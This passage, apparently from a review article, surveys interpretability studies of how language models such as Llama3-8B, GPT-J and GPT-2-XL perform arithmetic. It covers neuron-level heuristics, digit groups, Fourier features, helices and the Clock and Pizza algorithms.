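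Nikankin and colleagues next patched the neurons in these MLPs one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. They ranked the neurons, kept the top 200 in each layer (about 1.5%), and replaced the activations of all the others with averages. The circuit remained highly faithful with only the top neurons, which total 3,200 for each operation across layers 16 to 31.

Each operation has its own list of neurons, but the lists overlap a lot. Nikankin and colleagues describe roughly 45% of each operation's neurons as unique, based on an average overlap of 54% between two operations (shared neurons divided by neurons on at least one of the two lists). If two lists are the same length, a 54% overlap means that each shares about 70% of its neurons with the other.

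The first MLP also needs only about 1% of its neurons. It acts on each operand separately, before any information has moved between them, and adds simple facts about the number. One neuron responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and a third to numbers that end in 8. This helps explain how a model that receives 68 as a single token can use its last digit.

### Mapping what a neuron responds to

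Nikankin and colleagues drew a map for each of the 3,200 neurons. The vertical axis is the first operand, the horizontal axis is the second, and the colour of each point shows the neuron's activation at the equals sign for that pair. A complete map covers every pair of operands from 0 to 300.

A neuron that follows a simple rule produces a simple shape on a plot of the two operands. If it responds when the second operand is between 100 and 150, the shape is a vertical stripe. If it responds to sums between 150 and 180, the shape is a diagonal band, because problems with the same sum, such as 100 + 60 and 80 + 80, lie on the same diagonal. For subtraction, the band slopes the other way. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 8 produces parallel diagonal lines ten units apart.

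The map shows when a neuron is active, but not how it affects the answer. To find its effect, the researchers applied the logit lens to the neuron's value vector. They found two main kinds of neuron.

In a direct heuristic, the neuron's activation depends on both operands, and its value vector raises the logits of suitable answers. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range more likely.

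In an indirect heuristic, the activation depends on only one operand, and the value vector usually doesn't favour any recognisable set of answers. One addition neuron in layer 16 responds to operands below 100, but the tokens it favours most include 922, 169, 322 and 258. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons supply information to later layers. If so, the "unordered combination" of rules they describe has some order, because the indirect heuristics have to act before the neurons that depend on them.

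### Matching the maps to rules

After looking through many maps, the researchers defined five types of rule. All the examples come from Llama3-8B.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Versions tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Lengths of 10, 30, 50 and 100 (2, 10 and 100 for division) | An addition neuron for results from 240 to 270, whose ten strongest tokens are 250 to 259 |
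| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a given remainder | Division by 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15 | A multiplication neuron for multiples of 13, whose strongest tokens include 585, 936 and 546 |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result fits a three-digit template | Templates such as "1.2", where the dot stands for any digit | An addition neuron for results with a 6 in the tens place, whose strongest tokens include 164, 163 and 464 |
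| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | Only one version | A subtraction neuron whose strongest token is 0 |
| Multiple results | The answer belongs to a small, unrelated set | Sets of two to four answers, for division only | A neuron for the answers 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. Take neuron 2850 in layer 29 and the rule that a sum lies between 150 and 180:

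1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. Use the logit lens to find how much its value vector raises each possible answer. For every pair, multiply the activation by the score of the correct sum. The product measures how much the neuron helps the model to get that addition right. (For indirect heuristics, the program skips this step and uses the activations alone.)
3. List all the pairs that fit the rule. The list includes 70 + 81 but not 12 + 181, and it has 5,146 pairs in total.
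4. Take the 5,146 pairs with the highest products and count how many are on the list. If at least 60% are, the neuron gets the label.

The program gave 91% of the 3,200 neurons at least one label. To choose the 60% threshold, Nikankin and colleagues estimated by hand how many false and missed matches different thresholds would produce.

The same threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Only 5.7% of all additions have a sum between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to this range would normally score about 0.06, and a score of 0.6 is strong evidence for the range rule. Half of all additions have an even sum, so a neuron unrelated to even numbers would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.6 is much weaker evidence for the even-sum rule.

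The labels can also be inexact. The program tests only certain intervals, so a neuron that responds to operands from 105 to 205 gets the label for 100 to 200. One subtraction neuron is labelled "divisible by 8", but its ten strongest tokens, including 192, 384, 288 and 576, are all divisible by 16. The neuron labelled in the table for a 6 in the tens place responds most strongly to numbers that end in 63 or 64, so its label describes only part of what it does.

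### How the rules produce 158

Nikankin and colleagues show three neurons that are active together for "226 - 68 =". The first responds when the second operand is between 5 and 25 above a multiple of 50, and 68 is 18 above 50. It is an indirect heuristic, so it doesn't itself favour the answer, 158. The second is the neuron for results between 150 and 180, and the third responds to results that end in 8.

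The two direct rules still allow 158, 168 and 178. A rule that favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would pick out 158, since 168 leaves no remainder and 178 leaves 1. This rule is only an illustration, though the researchers did test for remainders on division by 3, among others.

The rules don't actually eliminate answers. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers it favours, and the model picks the number with the highest total. If each of these rules added exactly 1, some of the totals would be:

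| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 on division by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 170 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer wins even though every rule also supports wrong answers. If the remainder rule failed, 158 would tie with 168 and 178, and other neurons would have to break the tie. A real calculation involves far more neurons, with contributions of different sizes, so one rule failing usually matters less than in this example.

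The labels describe when a neuron is active but don't explain what activates it. The neuron for 150 to 180 needs some information about the size of the difference to respond to "226 - 68 =" but not to "226 - 168 =". Earlier layers might supply this through other narrow rules, or through periodic number representations called Fourier features, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as part of the mechanism.

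### Removing the rules

If a neuron's label describes what the neuron does, removing the neuron should mainly hurt the model's performance on problems that fit the label. Nikankin and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first removed one rule at a time. To remove the rule "the first operand is even", for example, they set the activation of every neuron with that label to zero. They then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the rule and 100 that didn't, all of which it had originally answered correctly. On problems that fit the rule, accuracy started at an average of 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain why the starting figure is below 100%. On the other problems, accuracy fell by less on average.

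According to the researchers, the fall wasn't larger because some neurons don't respond to every problem that fits their rule, and because each problem involves several rules, so the others can still support the right answer.

The gap between the two sets of problems is weaker evidence for the labels than it seems. The program labels a neuron according to the problems where the neuron contributes most, so setting the neuron to zero would do more damage on those problems even if the label described only a side effect of what the neuron does.

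In the other test, they started from a single problem, such as "226 - 68 =". They listed all the rules that fit the operands and the answer, then removed the neurons that matched those rules best. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from rules that didn't fit the problem. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when the removed neurons matched rules that fit the problem. The effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

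The result shows that the labels contain real information, because the researchers used nothing else to choose the neurons for each problem. But they predicted only that the model would fail, and the rules should also let them predict how. For example, if the neurons for answers ending in 8 stop working, the model should still give an answer of about the right size.

### Why some answers are wrong

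Llama3-8B gets 3% of additions and 16% of multiplications wrong. Nikankin and colleagues considered two explanations. A problem might fit too few rules, or it might fit enough rules but their neurons don't support the right answer strongly enough. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong.

The problems that the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, so the errors didn't come from a shortage of rules. But in total, those neurons raised the logit of the correct answer slightly less.

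That only slightly favours the weak-support explanation, because the samples and the difference are both small. Any mechanism that works through these neurons would also tend to support the right answer less when the model makes a mistake. A better test would use the rules to predict which wrong answer the model gives.

### The rules during training

The model might have learned a different method early in training and replaced it with heuristics later. To check, Nikankin and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, because its developers published copies of the model from many points in training. They studied copies from every 10,000 steps, starting at step 23,000 and ending with the final step, 143,000.

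The final set of heuristic neurons developed gradually, with more neurons having their final labels in later copies. Earlier copies also contained heuristic neurons that later lost their labels, but these mattered less. On average, the neurons that kept their labels accounted for 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution at each stage.

The researchers also repeated the test on single problems in each copy, removing 5, 10 or 25 matching neurons per layer. With 25 removed, accuracy was close to zero at every stage. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues say this makes another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

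The experiment makes it unlikely that Pythia switched from a completely separate set of neurons to this one after step 23,000. The researchers left out earlier steps because the model was still poor at arithmetic. Even the finished Pythia gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so its training may not show how a model that is good at arithmetic learns to do it. Removing the labelled neurons would also ruin the answers if those neurons were parts of an algorithm.

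### Changing the last digit on purpose

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried to make a model give a particular wrong answer. They worked mainly with Llama3-8B and addition. For "120 + 16 =", they wanted an answer ending in 7 instead of the correct 136.

They began with 320 neurons from layers 16 to 31, chosen by activation patching. Setting them all to zero reduced accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons had no effect. Addition therefore depends heavily on a smaller set of neurons than the 200 per layer that Nikankin and colleagues kept.

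Du and colleagues then tried to label these neurons using the same 60% threshold, but with only rules about a single digit of the result, such as "ends in 6" or "has a 3 in the tens place". Of the 320 neurons, 66 (about 20%) matched any of these rules. This doesn't contradict the 91% that Nikankin and colleagues labelled, because they also allowed ranges, remainders and rules about the operands. The number of labelled neurons depends heavily on which rules the researchers include.

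Next, they trained a linear classifier to read each digit of the result from all 320 neurons, and it was more than 90% accurate. The neurons together therefore encode the digits, even though most don't match a digit rule individually. The classifier's weights showed which neurons were most informative about each digit.

To change a final 6 into a 7, for example, the researchers set the 50 most informative neurons for 6 to zero and the 50 most informative for 7 to their average activations on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, this produced the intended last digit in an average of 81.4% of problems. The equivalent change to the tens digit worked in 68.1%.

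This is stronger evidence than a fall in accuracy, because the researchers predicted a specific digit and usually got it. The result shows that these neurons control the last digit, but not that each neuron follows its own rule, since the intervention copies an average pattern across many neurons and would also work if only the pattern as a whole encoded the digit.

Changing a digit to a neighbouring one usually worked, but changing it by 4 or 5 often failed, which we wouldn't expect if the model had separate rules for the ten digits. Changing a final 0 to 2 worked in 95.2% of cases, but changing it to 4 worked in only 29.9%. Changing 9 to 0 worked in 99.4%, so the model seems to treat these two digits as neighbours, as they would be on a circle. Du and colleagues suggest a connection with circular representations of numbers but did not test it.

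### Rules or pieces of digits

The calculation may divide more naturally by digit than by rule. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models work out the hundreds, tens and units of an answer with largely separate groups of neurons. On this view, a neuron for even results belongs to the units group, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belongs to the hundreds group.

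Researchers looked for neurons whose activations depended on the digits in one position. The units digits are 7 and 1 in both 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, for example, so a neuron in the units group should respond similarly to both. They then copied one group's activations from one addition into another. Copying the units group's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573.

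In Llama 3 8B, copying a group changed the answer to the predicted one in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In most cases, other combinations of digits became only slightly more likely, so the groups seem to control separate positions, though copying one often fails to change the answer.

In Llama 3 8B, these groups contain about 60% of the neurons in each layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The selection method partly explains the difference, because many neurons can vary with a digit without affecting the answer much.

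To see how the groups relate to heuristics, Baeumel and colleagues examined the 20 neurons in each group and layer that best distinguished the digits. Many followed rules like those Nikankin and colleagues had described, and the rule usually fitted the group. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The researchers describe this check as small and preliminary.

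Some rules don't fit this account well. Whether a number falls between 150 and 180 depends on both its hundreds and tens digits. Whether a three-digit number is divisible by 8 depends on all three digits, yet Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction neuron labeled with divisibility by 8. Such neurons may belong to several groups, or the digit groups may describe only part of the mechanism.

Carrying is also a problem for a purely digit-by-digit account. The main experiments used only additions without a carry. In another test, the researchers copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, which has a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If the group also held the carry, the answer should have been 582. But 572 gained much more probability than 582, so the model probably handles the carry somewhere else.

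Both studies of Llama depend on its multi-digit tokens. Baeumel and colleagues also looked at Gemma 2 9B, which has one token per digit, as it predicts the first digit of the answer. They found a very large hundreds group, a tens group that shrank sharply after a few layers, and no units group. They suggest that the model uses the tens to check for a carry. If Gemma adds with a bag of heuristics, it would therefore not need a rule such as "the answer ends in 8" at this step.

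### The same neurons for symbols, words and code

Naganna and colleagues asked whether the heuristic neurons also work when the problem isn't written in symbols. They gave Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the format. For example, Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of multiplications in code, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% in word problems.

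For each operation, the researchers ranked the late-layer neurons separately in each format and looked for neurons that were near the top in all of them. The lists overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, so the formats are most likely to share the most important neurons.

The shared neurons can do most of the calculation in the late layers. When Naganna and colleagues replaced all the other neurons in those layers with their averages, performance on addition and subtraction nearly matched the full model's, as long as they started from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. Performance fell rapidly when they removed only the shared neurons, but changed little when they removed the same number of random neurons.

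When Mamidanna and colleagues restricted Llama-3-8B's attention, it failed on word problems and code. The shared neurons suggest that it failed because it needs extra steps to find the operands in those formats, not because it calculates differently. Naganna and colleagues left attention and the early layers intact, so the model could still read the problem normally before the late neurons acted.

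They then used the shared neurons to repair mistakes. If the model got 17 × 23 right in Python but wrong in symbols, for example, they copied the shared neurons' activations at the last position from the Python run into the run with symbols. They tested up to 600 such problems for each operation and pair of formats.

When the lists held about 50 neurons per layer, the transfer repaired over 97% of failed additions and subtractions written in symbols, whether the activations came from code or from word problems. For multiplication, it repaired 80–85%. For division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when the activations came from code. Copying random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

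Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. The transfer does show that an activation pattern from one format has the right effect in another. But the saved activations come from late layers of a run that had already found the answer, so copying them largely supplies the answer. The repair would work just as well if the original mistake had happened earlier, for example because attention heads brought the wrong information about an operand. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the formats share an output mechanism than it is of why the model fails.

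### What the changing labels mean

If a neuron does the same job in all three formats, it should get the same labels in each. Naganna and colleagues ran Nikankin and colleagues' matching program on the shared neurons, once for each format. They grouped the labels into broad families, such as "result range" and "operand remainder", and counted how many neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats.

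| Operation, Llama-3-8B | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Same families in all three formats | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Agreement averages only 30.6%. In Llama-3.2-1B, it ranges from 6.0% for division to 36.0% for addition. These figures are well above chance, so the labels aren't arbitrary, but most neurons don't keep exactly the same ones.

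Partial agreement is much higher. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap between a neuron's families in two formats, calculated like the overlap between operations, averages 0.75. Some of this overlap occurs because a few families are very common. For multiplication, the measured overlap is 0.76, but randomly reassigning the labels still gives 0.57.

Exact agreement is harder to reach for neurons with several labels. For addition in symbols, the program assigned 2,304 labels to at most 594 neurons, or about four each. If a neuron belongs to three families and each has an independent two-in-three chance of appearing in all the formats, there is only about a 30% chance that all three will. The 60% threshold makes exact agreement even less likely, because a neuron that scores 0.61 for a rule in symbols and 0.59 in code loses the label in code even though its behaviour has hardly changed.

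The families are also so broad that a neuron responding to results from 150 to 180 in symbols and from 250 to 300 in code would count as a perfect match, because both are result ranges. The 30.6% therefore doesn't measure how often a neuron keeps the same specific rule.

Many labels also overlap for arithmetic reasons. Every number that ends in 8 is even and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so a neuron that favours such numbers may get a digit-pattern label, a remainder label or both. Nikankin and colleagues gave one addition neuron three labels, for results from 240 to 270, results from 250 to 300 and results with a 5 in the tens place. All three roughly describe its preference for results from 250 to 259. When researchers remove the neurons assigned to one rule, they may therefore be removing neurons that are also assigned to several others.

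Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the rule types, and that the model may use different categories. The transfer experiment suggests that this is a practical problem, because it shows that the neurons have much the same effect on the answer in each format even though their labels change. It is therefore safer to treat a label such as "result between 150 and 180" as a rough summary of one activation map than as the neuron's fixed function.

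This leaves the results on groups of neurons largely intact, since a few hundred neurons per layer can produce the answer however we describe their individual roles. But it weakens the claim that each neuron "implements" a particular rule. It also makes a list of rules less useful for predicting the model's behavior, because a list made from symbols may not be accurate for code.

Result labels seem more dependable than operand labels. For addition in Llama-3-8B, the program assigned 387 result-range labels in symbols, 389 in code and 411 in word problems, compared with 167, 96 and 175 operand-range labels. These totals don't show whether the same neurons kept their labels, but the difference makes sense because the three formats present the operands differently, while the answer is the same number token in each.

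## Testing for an algorithm in periodic number features

Du and colleagues suspected a circular arrangement of digits but didn't test for one. Other researchers have found circular arrangements of numbers inside language models, and some argue that a model adds two numbers by adding their angles on the circle. That would be an algorithm, with the angles as its intermediate quantities. Researchers know what such an algorithm looks like from small networks trained only on arithmetic, whose calculations they have traced in much more detail than those of language models.

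### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, where totals wrap round as on a clock (three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock). In their task, totals wrapped round at 113 instead of 12. They trained the model on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and it soon got all of those right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it also got nearly all the unseen pairs right, so it was no longer relying on memorised sums.

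The network had learned to place each number on several circles. On a circle with period T, the number n has the angle

θ = 360° × n / T

and the network stores this position as two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ. If the operands have angles α and β, the angle-sum identities give the coordinates of their sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Each possible answer also has an angle, γ, and the network scores it with

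cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when γ matches α + β. Researchers now call this procedure the Clock algorithm.

On a circle of period 10, each step is 36°, and we can add 36 and 59 by adding their angles. The angle of 36 is 1,296°, or 216° after three full turns, and the angle of 59 is 324° after five. They add up to 540°, or 180° after one full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. In coordinates, 36 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 59 is at (0.81, −0.59), and the identities give (−1, 0). On a circle of period 100, each step is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95, and neither calculation needs a carry.

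The period-100 circle may seem to make the others unnecessary. But 94 is only 3.6° away from 95 on that circle, so it scores 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead. Shorter periods separate the two. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which researchers later found in language models, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
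| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 93 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The closest competitor below 100 is now 85, so a model that adds this way should often be off by exactly 10. 195 ties with 95 on every circle, so the model also needs a longer period or some other measure of size.

Nanda and colleagues checked in four ways that their network follows this procedure:

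- The vectors for the input numbers vary almost entirely at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them.
- The step from neurons to logits uses almost only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along one of them, the MLP produces roughly 44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β, which is very close to the identity for cos(α + β).
- For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation.
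- Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

This is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because the formula predicts the values inside the network as well as its answers.

### The same circle with a different procedure

Evidence that a network places numbers on a circle doesn't show that it adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add on a clock with 59 hours and found a second procedure, which they call Pizza. A Pizza network also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from that line.

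On the period-10 circle, the midpoint of 36 and 59 lies at 270°, and so does the midpoint of 37 and 58. The second midpoint is further from the centre, which gives the network a stronger signal. For 36 + 51, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line, so this circle can't give an answer. The Clock algorithm can still compute that sum.

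This weakness makes it possible to tell the procedures apart. In a Clock network, the score for the right answer shouldn't depend on how far apart the operands are. In a Pizza network, the score contains an extra factor:

|cos((α − β) / 2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

Zhong and colleagues found that in a network whose attention weights they held constant, the logit for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the operands. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. A network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on distance.

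The researchers suggest that the architecture influences which procedure a network learns. The Clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy for an ordinary MLP to compute.

Other networks used neither. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy met the researchers' strict test for circular number vectors, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a common description of such solutions.

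### Working digit by digit

Small transformers can also learn something like school addition. The one-layer model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) adds five-digit numbers using separate sub-tasks for adding two digits, making a carry, and handling digit pairs that add up to 9, which pass on any carry they receive. Ablation showed that a second model, with a different random start and training method, used the same sub-tasks. Both models could pass a carry through one such pair but not through several in a row, as in 44,445 + 55,555.

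*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) traces a longer chain of carries, which its model computes before it outputs the first digit of the answer. For the thousands digit, two attention heads add the digits, a third head supplies the carry, and the MLPs combine their outputs.

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a similar division of labor in two-layer models. The first layer mostly adds digits, the second layer's attention determines where a carry is needed, and the final MLP adds it. The paper also reports suggestive evidence of this procedure in three language models with seven billion parameters each.

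All these small networks learned only arithmetic, so they show what a transformer can learn but don't establish what a language model learns from ordinary text.

### Long and short periods in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for circular features in GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on additions of numbers up to 260, which raised its accuracy on new sums to 99.7%.

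The model seemed to approach the answer gradually when viewed through the logit lens. Between layers 20 and 30, its prediction was often within 10 of the right answer but rarely exact. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and other layers favoured numbers ending in 8, like the correct answer, 108.

The researchers then used a Fourier transform to split each layer's pattern of logits into waves. The patterns contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the MLPs also produced strong waves with much longer periods. A long wave raises the logits of numbers of about the right size, while a short one raises the logits of numbers with the right remainder, such as all the even numbers.

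To test whether the model uses these waves, the researchers filtered them out of the attention layers, the MLPs or both:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (period above about 10) | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short (period of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly finds its last digit. Removing the short-period features from both the MLPs and attention hurts performance much more than removing them from attention alone, so the division isn't complete.

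The errors fit this explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but ended in the right digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. But a bag of heuristics could fail the same way, since range rules would contribute mostly long waves and last-digit rules mostly short ones.

The short waves seem to come from pre-training on text. When GPT-2-XL was trained on the same sums from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no strong short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54.0% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs when it was given fixed number vectors from a pre-trained model.

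Without fine-tuning, models mostly made errors that were multiples of 10. These made up 93% of errors for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2, which both answered after four worked examples, and all errors for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. We would expect this from the scores for 95 and 85, but a dropped carry or a faulty range rule would also produce errors of 10.

### A helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. The prompts included short instructions and used operands from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia did far better than in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, which used larger numbers and no instructions.

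In GPT-J, the state at a number's position varied with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and its main direction of variation was roughly a straight line from 0 to 99. The researchers therefore modelled the state for a number a as a combination of nine functions, with a matrix C that they fitted by regression:

state(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(360°a/T), sin(360°a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. Here, four circles share one line.

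A good fit wouldn't show that the model uses the helix, so the researchers tested this by patching. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt such as "21 + 59 =" and replaced the state at the 21 with the helix fit's approximation of the state for 36. They then measured how much this raised the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. For comparison, they patched in the real state for 36, as well as approximations of it from the circles without the line, the top nine PCA directions, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J for this task and five others.

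| Task | Real state | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a on division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

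For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real state, compared with about 74% for PCA, even though PCA isn't limited to circles and a line. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit just anything. But PCA did better than the helix on division, multiplication and the equation, so GPT-J's number states must also contain something the helix doesn't capture.

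Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the calculation through GPT-J:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both operands to the last position.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

Stolfo and colleagues had found the same boundary in GPT-J between MLPs that work with the operands and MLPs that work with the result. The two studies used different prompts and measurements, which makes the evidence for the boundary stronger.

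Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of the 20 carry the operands. Another five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, take the finished sum from earlier MLPs and pass it on to the logits. Only the remaining four could help compute the sum, so the MLPs must do most of the addition. This suggests another reading of the GPT-2-XL results, in which some attention layers may have been repeating a last digit that MLPs had already computed.

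At the last position, patching in a helix for the sum alone sometimes reproduced the effect of patching in the real state better than 27 PCA directions did. With only 1% of its neurons intact and the rest mean-ablated, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. The inputs to these neurons are periodic in a, b or a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with fitted waves, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

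Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that MLPs 14 to 18 use the angle-sum identities to get from two helices to a third, but they couldn't isolate this step, and they note that Nanda and colleagues hadn't isolated it in the small network either. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1-8B. They suggest that this is because Llama uses a different type of MLP, and that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

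### Six months after August

Months are a good test because a model could add them on a 12-month circle. August would be at 240°, and moving six months would add 180°. The total, 420°, is a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of February. Llama-3.1-8B does arrange the months in a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February.

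To locate the calculation, the researchers searched for a few directions in the residual stream that hold one quantity, such as the starting month, and patched only those. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month at the last position with nearly 100% success. Just after that MLP, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, but swapping the answer now worked every time. Weekdays, hours and ordinary additions gave similar results. At the last position, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the two inputs.

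If the model computes 14 when asked for the month six months after August, its internal state should be interchangeable with the state for "6 + 8 =". Patching the state from that sum into a question about months made the model output "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from "six months after August" into an addition made it output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting answers with extra hundreds, the output was the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never a month. The states for sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. Even when the model had answered a question about months incorrectly, patching produced the right sum in 63% of cases.

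We would expect the extra hundred if the number lies on circles of period 100 or less, where 14 and 114 have the same position. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not need to represent the hundreds for such small sums.

To test the circles directly, the researchers trained probes on only ordinary additions to read the sum's position on circles of various periods. They then used the directions the probes found to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", moving the sum's position on the circles from 7 to 6 should produce June instead of July. These changes generally produced the intended answers, which is strong evidence that all four tasks, including addition, share the circles. However, the researchers had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal, so other features probably matter too.

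### Twenty-eight neurons

In layer 18's MLP, 28 of the roughly 14,000 neurons account for most of the MLP's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary additions from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and setting the rest to zero left accuracy at 86%, with most of the extra errors on sums of two large numbers. The researchers think they may have missed some neurons with long periods.

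The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and its neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, so the period-5 group points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of the residual stream, which may matter because the angle-sum identities also require multiplication. In problems about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number of steps. In ordinary addition, both readings depend on both operands.

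Some of these neurons, taken individually, look like narrow rules. One period-5 neuron multiplies two signals, one for starting hours divisible by 5 and one for steps that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Another is active only when both numbers are even, although two odd numbers also have an even sum. When the researchers removed that neuron and its counterpart for odd sums, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as expected from the scores for 94 and 95.

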